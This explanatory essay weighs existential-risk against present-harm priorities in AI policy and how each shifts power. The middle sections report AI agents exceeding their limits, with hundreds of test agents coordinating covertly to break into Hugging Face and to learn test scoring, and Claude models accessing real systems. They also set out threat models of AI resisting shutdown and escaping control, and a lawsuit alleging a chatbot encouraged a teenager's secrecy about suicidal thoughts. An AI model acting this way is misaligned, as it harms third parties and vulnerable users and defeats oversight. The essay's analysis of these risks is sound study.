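# Existential Risk or Present Harms: How the Choice of AI Priorities Shapes Power Between Countries, Citizens and Companies

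## What are existential risks and present harms, and how did AI policy divide over them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy consists of the laws, standards and public spending with which governments try to shape how companies and public bodies build and use AI. Since at least 2016, people who work on it have disagreed about what should come first. Some want governments to start with existential risk, the chance that advanced AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Some would start with harms that people already suffer, such as a biased score in a courtroom or a faked pornographic image. Others put economic growth, or the race with China, ahead of both. The order matters because money, legislative time and expert staff are limited, and because whoever gets the job of dealing with a danger usually gets new authority too.

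### Definitions

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) applies the term to anything that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Extinction is one of four classes of existential risk in the paper. In the others, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity (for example, because a stable world regime blocks all further change), reaches it in a form that is bad beyond repair, or reaches it in a good form and later ruins itself. If an AI system escaped its developers' control, took over the networks and factories that people depend on, and nobody could ever correct it or switch it off, that would be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived, because the loss would be permanent.

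Congress defined the term more narrowly in a 2022 act on disaster planning, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The act limits "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction, and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events grave enough to harm or set back civilization on a global scale.

A catastrophic risk, in the broader sense common in AI law, is a risk of very large harm that humanity could survive. An example would be a terrorist group releasing a pathogen with a model's help and killing thousands of people. Legislators like the concept because they can attach a number to it. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or damage above $1 billion. The act applies to frontier models, the most capable AI models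 of their time. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the causes the legislature had in mind: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or crime that a model carries out without meaningful human intervention, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A politician who promises action on "catastrophic" AI risk may mean a risk to fifty people, to all eight billion, or to any number in between.

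Present harms are those that AI already causes or is about to cause. One of the best-known examples is software that American judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Present harms also include surveillance, fraud, deepfakes, job loss and harm to children.

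### Soon or late, severe or moderate

People often call these two sets of concerns "long-term" and "near-term". These labels conflate when a harm will arrive with how bad it will be. Bostrom measured the seriousness of a risk by its scope, severity and probability, not its timing, so an existential catastrophe would belong to the same category whether it happened next year or in 2090.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, reject both labels as inaccurate. Bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, so "near-term" is a poor name for them, while systems that their makers cannot control may do serious damage within a decade, if they are not doing it already. (The labels are also a little insulting. "Near-term" hints at short sight, and "long-term" flatters whoever claims it.)

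So a catastrophe may be close, and a more moderate harm may still lie ahead. Mass job loss is an example of the second, although it is usually listed as a "near-term" harm. *Weighing the Risks*, an article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, recalls that people once thought truck drivers would soon lose their jobs to automation. When capable AI arrived, it threatened artists more. A government that had prepared a retraining scheme for drivers would have planned for the wrong workers.

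The two sets of concerns differ in the kind of evidence available. ProPublica could compare risk scores with what defendants later did, but nobody can compile such a record for human extinction before it is too late to act. Much of the disagreement is about whether policy should respond to documented harm or informed forecasts, and classifying harms as present or future doesn't capture that question well.

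### How the division formed

An early complaint came from Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, two US-based scholars who had helped organise White House workshops on AI in the summer of 2016. They argued in *Nature* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from systems already in use in hospitals and courtrooms (Crawford and Calo, 2016). They called this a blind spot, because researchers had no agreed method for assessing how such systems affected people over time.

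Crawford and Calo cited Chicago, where police used algorithmic "heat maps" to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the maps made police more likely to target those people and did not reduce crime. They also cited a system for predicting complications in pneumonia patients, which would have had doctors send people with asthma home. The hospital had always moved asthmatics straight to intensive care, so they seldom appeared in the records of patients who went on to need more care, and the software classified them as low-risk. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to support "social-systems analysis", which studies how a technology affects everyone it touches, from design to regulation. At that stage the argument was mostly about researchers' attention and grants.

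In March 2023 the dispute became an argument about law. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. It also called for new regulators dedicated to AI and official tracking of large pools of compute (the processing power used to train and run models).

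The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) replied to the letter within days. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google had dismissed from its AI ethics team, led the institute. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) called the letter's dangers hypothetical and its tone fearmongering. They objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way, and named three: worker exploitation and mass data theft, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few.

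That charge was too strong. The signatories had asked whether machines should be allowed to flood the public with propaganda and automate all jobs away. They had also called for liability and for watermarks on synthetic media, which Gebru and colleagues welcomed, and had cited "Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 critique of large language models from which Gebru and her co-authors took their name. The two groups differed more deeply over who should make decisions about AI and who was to blame for its harms. Both held that unelected technology leaders must not make these decisions, but Gebru and colleagues would not leave them to academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money either. They wanted a say for the people affected by AI, among them migrants at "digital border walls", gig workers, and artists whose work companies had taken. They also insisted that the firms that build the products are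 responsible for them, whereas the signatories worried about "digital minds".

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement calling for the prevention of human extinction by AI to be "a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories that day. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Center also wrote in the release that it was crucial to address the harms people were already feeling, but the widely reported statement didn't mention them. It didn't propose a remedy either, though the comparison with nuclear war most naturally suggests action by states.

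*Nature* took the opposite side in a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared the talk of doom to a magician's sleight of hand, which draws attention from the real issues, and argued that such talk helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price thought this reckless. He replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss a danger that leading scientists took seriously, and that a government can care about both kinds of risk.

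By the time the British government held the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the dispute was partly about who was invited. More than 100 organisations and experts, including trade union federations and Amnesty International, criticised the summit in a letter to the prime minister, published in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). They called it a "closed door event" that focused too much on remote existential risks from systems whose makers were helping to write the rules. The first present harm they listed was being "fired from your job by algorithm".

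In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, US vice-president Kamala Harris (2023) tried to widen the terms "existential" and "AI safety" to cover present harms as well. She described a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She proposed that "AI safety" should mean the full spectrum of risk. This is effective rhetoric and makes a fair point about whose losses count, but as a definition it removes the distinction between one ruined life and the end of all lives, which governments need if they are to plan for either.

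The 28 countries at Bletchley and the European Union also acknowledged both concerns. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they affirmed the need to address bias, privacy and fairness. They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, though they did not use the word "existential". They mostly welcomed other bodies' existing efforts on everyday harms, but for frontier models they set out their own agenda of safety testing, public-sector expertise, a research network and further summits.

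Bristow and colleagues identify two real disagreements behind the accusations. The first is about probability. Researchers on the existential side expect that developers will eventually build autonomous systems nobody can control, while many on the other side think this extremely unlikely for the foreseeable future. The second is about values. People who count every life equally, including future lives, tend to prioritize preventing the largest possible loss, while those who give priority to the worst-off tend to focus on people AI is already hurting. Bristow and colleagues stress that these are stereotypes, that many people fit neither, and that the camps support many of the same regulations. In late September 2026, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) described the dispute as a debate among a range of competing factions rather than between two sides.

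### The camp that puts competition first

One group ranks neither concern first. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders divide the field into doomsayers, who fear extinction; reformers, who fight present harms; and warriors, who talk about competitiveness and national security. Some warriors fear that terrorists and criminals will gain access to powerful AI, while others fear that the United States will lose an arms race to China. Schneier and Sanders grant that some of these worries are sincere but think others are motivated by money.

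Schneier and Sanders openly sympathise with the reformers, and "doomsayer" is a label nobody would choose. Their categories are still useful, partly because some people fit more than one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the extinction statement, but they put him among the warriors, as someone who asks for rules against criminals and terrorists that small rivals could hardly afford to follow. The investor Reid Hoffman, also on their list of warriors, wanted to accelerate the technology. The warriors are thus only loosely allied. They agree that a country must not fall behind but disagree about whether regulation helps.

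This camp also seeks power. Schneier and Sanders observe that technology considered vital to national defence usually escapes oversight and limits on profit more easily, and that any gap in readiness becomes a reason for a bigger military budget. They conclude that the whole debate is also a contest over control, the distribution of resources, and who should answer for what goes wrong.

### Three relations and four forms of power

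Power is the ability to change what another actor does, or to decide which issues the two of them deal with. The choice of AI priorities can shift power between countries, between governments and their citizens, and between AI companies and governments. In each of these relationships, power takes four forms. Coercion is the use or threat of force or penalties. Control of resources means deciding whether others get things they need. Control of information means knowing what others do not, or deciding what they may learn. Control of the agenda means choosing which problems get attention.

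| Relation | Coercion | Resources | Information | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between countries | Military force, sanctions, trade bans | Advanced chips, energy, skilled engineers | Knowledge of what a rival's models can do | Hosting summits, drafting declarations |
| Between governments and citizens | Police, courts, border controls | Benefits, health care, public jobs | Surveillance by the state; disclosure to the public | Deciding which complaints lead to laws |
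| Between AI companies and governments | Fines and bans by governments; threats by companies to withdraw a service | Models and compute on one side, public contracts on the other | Test results, incident reports, training data | Lobbying, open letters, seats on expert panels |

The balance of power differs among countries, between governments and citizens, and between governments and AI companies. No higher authority can enforce agreements between countries, so each country's power depends largely on what it can withhold from the others. Governments can use force and law against citizens, who can respond with votes, lawsuits and publicity. AI companies can't use force, but they know far more about their models than any ministry does, which puts regulators in a weak position when they must ask a company what its model can do.

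### From a named risk to a stronger enforcer

Priorities affect power because naming a risk makes some remedies look suitable and others irrelevant. Whoever carries out a remedy gains staff, money, information or legal powers.

California's SB 53, for example, addresses catastrophic risk by requiring disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, according to CalMatters, send summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An agency that Californians associate with wildfires and earthquakes therefore gets information about the inner workings of AI companies. If legislators had focused on discrimination in hiring, they would more likely have required bias tests and notices to job applicants, and a civil rights agency or the courts would have taken on the new work.

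The enforcer can be a private body. In Just Security's scheme, governments would address privacy, bias and the exploitation of workers through ordinary regulation, and would work with civil society on new problems such as convincing deepfakes. For uncontrollable AI, the greatest contribution would come from private-sector safety research, with governments in a supporting role as funders and as regulators of models. This would leave much of the response to the gravest danger to the companies that create it. Other people who fear the same danger want the state to halt those companies, so agreeing on a risk narrows the choice of remedy but doesn't settle it.

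Prioritizing a risk does not always lead to a specific remedy or give anyone the power to enforce one. The signatories of the extinction statement named a risk but proposed no remedy. At Bletchley, governments agreed on an agenda but created no authority with the power to compel companies to act. Some remedies, such as independent audits, can address several risks at once. An agency may also receive a duty but no budget to perform it.

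The main difficulty is that existing power may determine which risk gets priority. A defence ministry, a large company or a civil rights office may favour the risk that calls for more of what it already does, and gain further power once that risk is given priority. Showing which came first, the power or the priority, requires examining who held which powers before a risk rose to the top of the agenda, who pushed it there, and what each of them could do afterwards that they could not do before.

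## What is the case for putting existential risk first?

People who put existential risk first argue that governments should spend their money and staff time where it would prevent the largest expected loss, and must start some of the work before anyone can prove it necessary. They rarely claim that a wrongful arrest or a faked pornographic image doesn't matter. Their argument has four premises: everyone's life is at stake, the loss would be permanent, nobody could learn from a first failure, and safeguards take a long time to build. It also needs a believable account of how AI could do so much damage.

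### How people could lose control of AI

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate two routes to extinction. One runs through people who use AI to build weapons, such as an engineered pathogen, or who cause a disaster by accident. The other runs through AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests, and most of the literature concentrates on it. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.)

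The second route has five steps. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want from a system, just as King Midas did not foresee that his wish would turn his food to gold. Whatever goal the system ends up with, staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping that goal unchanged are useful intermediate goals. A system that can improve its own intelligence may then quickly become far more capable. When its operators notice that it isn't doing what they meant and try to shut it down or retrain it, it has a reason to resist. By then it may plan and persuade so much better than they do that they cannot regain control.

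None of this requires malice, but every step is a conjecture. If each step had a 60% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a chance of about 8%. At 20% each, it would be about 0.03%. So people who have studied the same systems can reach estimates hundreds of times apart.

### Why its holders want to act before there is proof

The premise about the stakes is the simplest. Price points out that emergency rooms admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending one real case home is so much worse than wasting a bed. Courts, in contrast, require strong evidence to convict, because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person. In both places, how bad a mistake would be determines how much evidence people demand. Price's rule, which he sums up as "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a possible failure, the less likely it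 must be before anyone may safely ignore it.

Extinction, unlike nearly every other harm, is permanent. If a faulty risk score keeps a man in prison, the government can't give him back those years, but it can compensate him and repeal the law that allowed the score. After an extinction, nobody would be left to compensate victims or change laws, and after a permanent loss of control over AI, the survivors would lack the means to do so.

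The third premise is that people may not be able to learn how to prevent an AI catastrophe by trial and error. Airlines became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and turned the lessons into checklists. Price argues that this method is not available for new kinds of danger. Swoboda and colleagues add that if superintelligent AI (AI far better than humans at almost everything) does threaten extinction, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. People can learn from the smaller failures that do happen, but lessons from a weak system may not hold for a much stronger one.

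These points support acting now because preparation takes time. Governments need tests that work, inspectors who understand them and, perhaps, agreements with rival countries, but they don't yet have even the tests. The researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has merely taught the model to pass them.

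Meanwhile, AI models are improving quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Two weeks later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that it was also getting harder to measure what the models can do.

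More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI laboratories have asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately pace AI development. *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, notes that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist but no chief executives. The tools for slowing down would take time to develop even if every government wanted them tomorrow.

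### An expected-value example

The argument is often associated with concern for people who will live thousands of years from now, but it can be made with only the 8 billion or so who are alive today. Let *p* be the probability that AI kills everyone within some period, say ten years, if governments do nothing new. Let *e* be the share of that risk that a policy removes. Then

expected lives saved = 8 billion × *p* × *e*.

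Suppose *p* is 10% and the policy removes one hundredth of the risk. The probability of extinction then falls by 0.1 percentage points, from 10% to 9.9%, and the expected saving is 8 billion × 0.001, or 8 million lives. This figure is an average, because the policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

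| Probability of extinction without the policy | Policy removes 10% of the risk | Policy removes 1% | Policy removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | 8 million | 80,000 |
| 1% | 8 million | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 8,000 | 80 |
| One in a million | 800 | 80 | fewer than 1 |

Now suppose the same money could pay for a public health programme that was certain to save 100,000 people. On this arithmetic the government should prefer the AI policy only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one in 80,000. That is a low hurdle if *p* is 10% and an impossible one if *p* is one in a million. (The comparison also counts nothing but deaths, which is unfair to policies against wrongful imprisonment or lost livelihoods.)

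The formula multiplies *p* and *e*, so overestimating either one tenfold inflates the result tenfold. Most of the public argument is about *p*, the probability of extinction, but *e*, the effect of the policy, is the less certain assumption because a policy can also increase the risk. A moratorium in one country, for example, might hand the lead to less careful developers in another. If a policy had a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by as much, the expected saving would drop from 8 million lives to 1.6 million. At even odds it would be zero, however large *p* was. A high estimate of *p* is therefore a good reason to look for policies that work, but it gives little reason to adopt any particular one.

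Counting future generations makes the stakes much larger. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, describes what is at risk as all the human life that would otherwise be lived until the sun burns out. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, each for a century, 10 million billion people would live in total. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth 10 trillion lives in expectation, and even a cut of one in a billion would be worth 10 million.

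Counting future people also changes which disasters come first. If only living people count, the death of everyone is slightly worse than the death of 99% of them. Extinction becomes vastly worse once future people count, because the survivors of a 99% disaster might eventually rebuild. Not everyone accepts this, since a person who never exists is not obviously a victim. A government does not have to settle that dispute if *p* and *e* are reasonably large. If they are small, the case for putting existential risk first depends on counting future generations.

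### The warnings of September 2026

The strongest public estimates of *p* come from people who build the systems. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, and *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) reported his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly.

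Two people still at Anthropic backed him publicly. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more worried.

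VandeHei and Allen think it would be reckless to disregard these researchers, because they see models before the public does. The two journalists also call the warnings vague and impossible to validate. Hubinger's 10% figure was a personal judgement with no published calculation behind it, and the three colleagues who agree may simply have heard the same arguments. Critics also accuse the companies of hype. But even if the risk were 1%, a tenth of Hubinger's estimate, the arithmetic would still favour action, provided that somebody had a policy that worked.

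The warnings are about systems that don't exist yet. Ten months earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing on LessWrong as evhub, 2025) had judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones. Good behaviour by today's models can't refute such a forecast, so evidence about how models fail is especially valuable.

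### The Hugging Face break-in

Some of that evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted several days. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

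X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that the attack surprised OpenAI's officials, and that on 18 August the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

To people who accept the existential-risk argument, the episode looked like a small version of what they had predicted. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, stressed that over the summer groups of agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. (So8res is the forum name of Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky.) The episode fits the step in the argument where a system pursues an intermediate goal that its makers never gave it, but a drive to learn a test's scoring rules is very far from a drive to get rid of humans. Moody (2026), in *AI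 Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, argued that calling such agents "rogue" misleadingly compares them to people and hides other important issues.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected it. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about a model's goals, but they are still good evidence about how containment fails, since Anthropic's first search missed one of the four.

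### METR's review of October 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. It rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) noted. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

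Both sides can use this finding. It doesn't support the belief that existing models are about to kill everyone. But models that are safe because they are weak lose that protection as they get stronger, and the reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had relied partly on experience with its earlier models to conclude that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely in newer ones. The same *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make that experience a poor guide.

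The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. METR had much more access and reached a similar view of a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

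### "Nobody can measure these probabilities"

Critics object that a figure like 10% is just a feeling expressed as a percentage. Price replies that people who manage risks often have to use rough, contested expert estimates, because doing nothing also has consequences.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put it at about 1 in 100. Neither group had a large statistical record, but the engineers were much closer to the truth. The shuttles eventually made 135 flights, two of which killed everyone aboard. The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the company that supplied the rocket seals had argued for hours that the cold made it too dangerous to fly. Their managers overruled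 them under pressure from NASA.

The example gives Price only limited support. As he admits, those engineers had designed the part whose failure they predicted, while AI researchers are forecasting the behaviour of machines that nobody has built. His reply shows that a government can't dismiss an estimate merely because it rests on judgement, but not that the estimate is accurate enough to rank extinction above a well-measured harm. This uncertainty is, if anything, a reason to first fund better measurement, which would be useful whichever side turned out to be right.

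Price also suggests commercial aviation's accident rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for an AI that could end the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one accident per 10 million flights. Hubinger's estimate is a million times higher. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one is a risk per flight and the other a risk per decade, but no sensible conversion would close a gap that large.

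Price's principle concerns which dangers a government may ignore. It doesn't settle which to deal with first, and Price wants institutions to handle long-term and short-term risks together. The argument for putting extinction first, rather than only treating it as serious, also needs the claim that the next official or the next million pounds would achieve more against extinction than against anything else.

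### "Tiny chances of vast losses can justify anything"

In an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence. Multiply an infinite loss by any probability above zero and the result is still infinite. On that logic, they write, governments should bomb data centres and outlaw the chips. They note that an asteroid could also end humanity, and that societies nevertheless spend little on preventing it because an impact is so improbable. (Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google, so it would be wrong to assume that everyone in the industry has the same interest in talk of doom.)

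Price answers that the probabilities leading scientists give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The worked example provides another answer. A calculation that counts only living people includes at most 8 billion lives, and it can show that a policy isn't worth adopting. If the risk were one in a million and a policy removed a hundredth of it, the expected saving would be 80 lives, and a government would do better to fix a dangerous road. If the risk from AI were as small as the risk from asteroids, modest spending would be the right response to both.

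The objection does succeed against the version of the case that counts every possible future person. In that version, a one-in-a-billion improvement in the odds of human survival is worth millions of lives, and almost any guess about the far future can outweigh almost any known suffering. Advocates who want to persuade a finance ministry are better off leaving the far future out of their argument.

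### "Nobody has explained how the agents would kill us"

Benthall, who favours regulating AI, divides risk into three factors: a hazard, the people or things exposed to it, and their vulnerability to it. He points out that in the popular scenario of an AI-designed virus, the hazard is the virus. If such viruses are feasible, somebody may eventually build one without AI, so a serious response would include public health institutions and liability for making dangerous pathogens. For the scenario in which AI comes to dominate humanity, he asks who supplies the energy and components, who pays for them, and how easily people could sabotage the supply.

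Richards and colleagues had made a similar case in 2023. They argued that AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive until the whole economy, from mines to data centres, ran without human labour. They thought this transition would take a long time and give people many chances to notice the danger and stop.

Swoboda and colleagues answer that the later checkpoints are unreliable. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people and persuade them to supply what it lacked, so it could use a factory without owning one. They consider the checkpoints before anyone builds such a system more promising. But their answer partly assumes what sceptics doubt. They start from the definition of superintelligence as an intellect far beyond the human in almost every field, and infer that the system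 could overcome practical obstacles, but great intelligence would not obviously be enough to obtain physical resources such as a power station.

The Hugging Face incident counts against the sceptics' confidence that people will notice in time, because hundreds of agents crossed a boundary before the company responsible understood what was happening. But it doesn't show how a stolen file could lead to the death of 8 billion people. Supporters can reply that they don't need to predict the exact method, just as a novice can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. That reply is partly fair, but the comparison leaves out the possibility of switching the AI off. Some writers also describe a slower route in which many smaller harms add up.

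Even a government that accepts the danger needs the missing detail to decide whom to put in charge. If the most likely route is an engineered virus, the new money and powers should go mainly to health agencies and laboratory inspectors. If it is an AI system that escapes its developer, they should go to officials who can enter an AI company, examine an unreleased model and order the company to stop training it.

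## What is the case for putting present harms first?

People who put present harms first argue that governments should begin with the harms AI is already causing, because officials can find out who is hurt, who is responsible and which laws apply. The people hurt often have little power. A job applicant can't inspect the software that rejected her, and few 15-year-olds know how a chatbot's design keeps them talking. If governments prepare for a possible catastrophe first, these people will continue to be harmed while they wait.

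Another argument for putting present harms first is that the benefits of acting on them are easier to estimate. Expected-value calculations about extinction rely on guesses about both the probability of the disaster and the effect of a policy. Present harms are already happening, and officials can often count cases before and after a new rule to see whether it worked.

This reasoning works fairly well for present harms from hiring software and chatbots, but badly for job loss, which may affect the most people.

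### Job applicants

Derek Mobley, a black American over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used recruitment software made by Workday, and was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, and in 2024 a federal judge, Rita Lin, held that a software supplier could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let him pursue his age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday, which denies discriminating, had told the court that its customers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue.

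Lin has not ruled that the software discriminates, but her decisions let applicants use a 1967 age discrimination law to sue a company that never employed them, without Congress first having to pass an AI law.

Employers often answer that a person makes the final choice, but that person may not correct the software's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 kinds of job, with advice from a simulated AI system whose racial bias the researchers controlled. Without biased advice, participants picked white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it up to about 90% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that this safeguard may fail, but it can't show how often real hiring software is biased, because the researchers set the bias themselves.

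### Young users of chatbots

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon confided in it. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, urged him to keep them from his family and continued the conversation when he was plainly in danger.

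The Raines blame the product's design, including a memory that stored intimate details, a humanlike manner, a tendency to agree with the user and constant encouragement to keep talking. All seven of their legal claims use existing law. Four concern defective design and failure to warn, each argued both as negligence and under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death and losses that Adam himself could have sued over.

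OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both sides are arguing from the same chat logs, which are a more detailed record than most harms leave but can't show what he would have done without the chatbot.

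This was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. An earlier one concerned Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities. The judge in that case let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

By December 2026 a San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes one plaintiff, a father in Lebanon whose son Mathias Habib died at 15. The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If OpenAI is right that it is a service, the stricter standards of product liability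 law won't apply, and the families will have a harder case to prove.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states also sued OpenAI, in separate complaints that share many passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that the company made false claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A practical advantage of suing over misleading claims is that a state generally doesn't need to prove that the chatbot caused any particular death.

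These lawsuits are not evidence of how common the harm is. Families sue after the worst outcomes, so court records leave out cases where a chatbot persuaded a child to call a helpline. The lawsuits justify investigation and safer design, but a government can't use them to calculate a rate of harm and compare it with other dangers to children.

### Workers

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path. That estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reproduces the comparison, with about 31.9 million actual jobs against about 33.4 million on the earlier path. White-collar employment has fallen by around 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy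 has added 4.4 million jobs.

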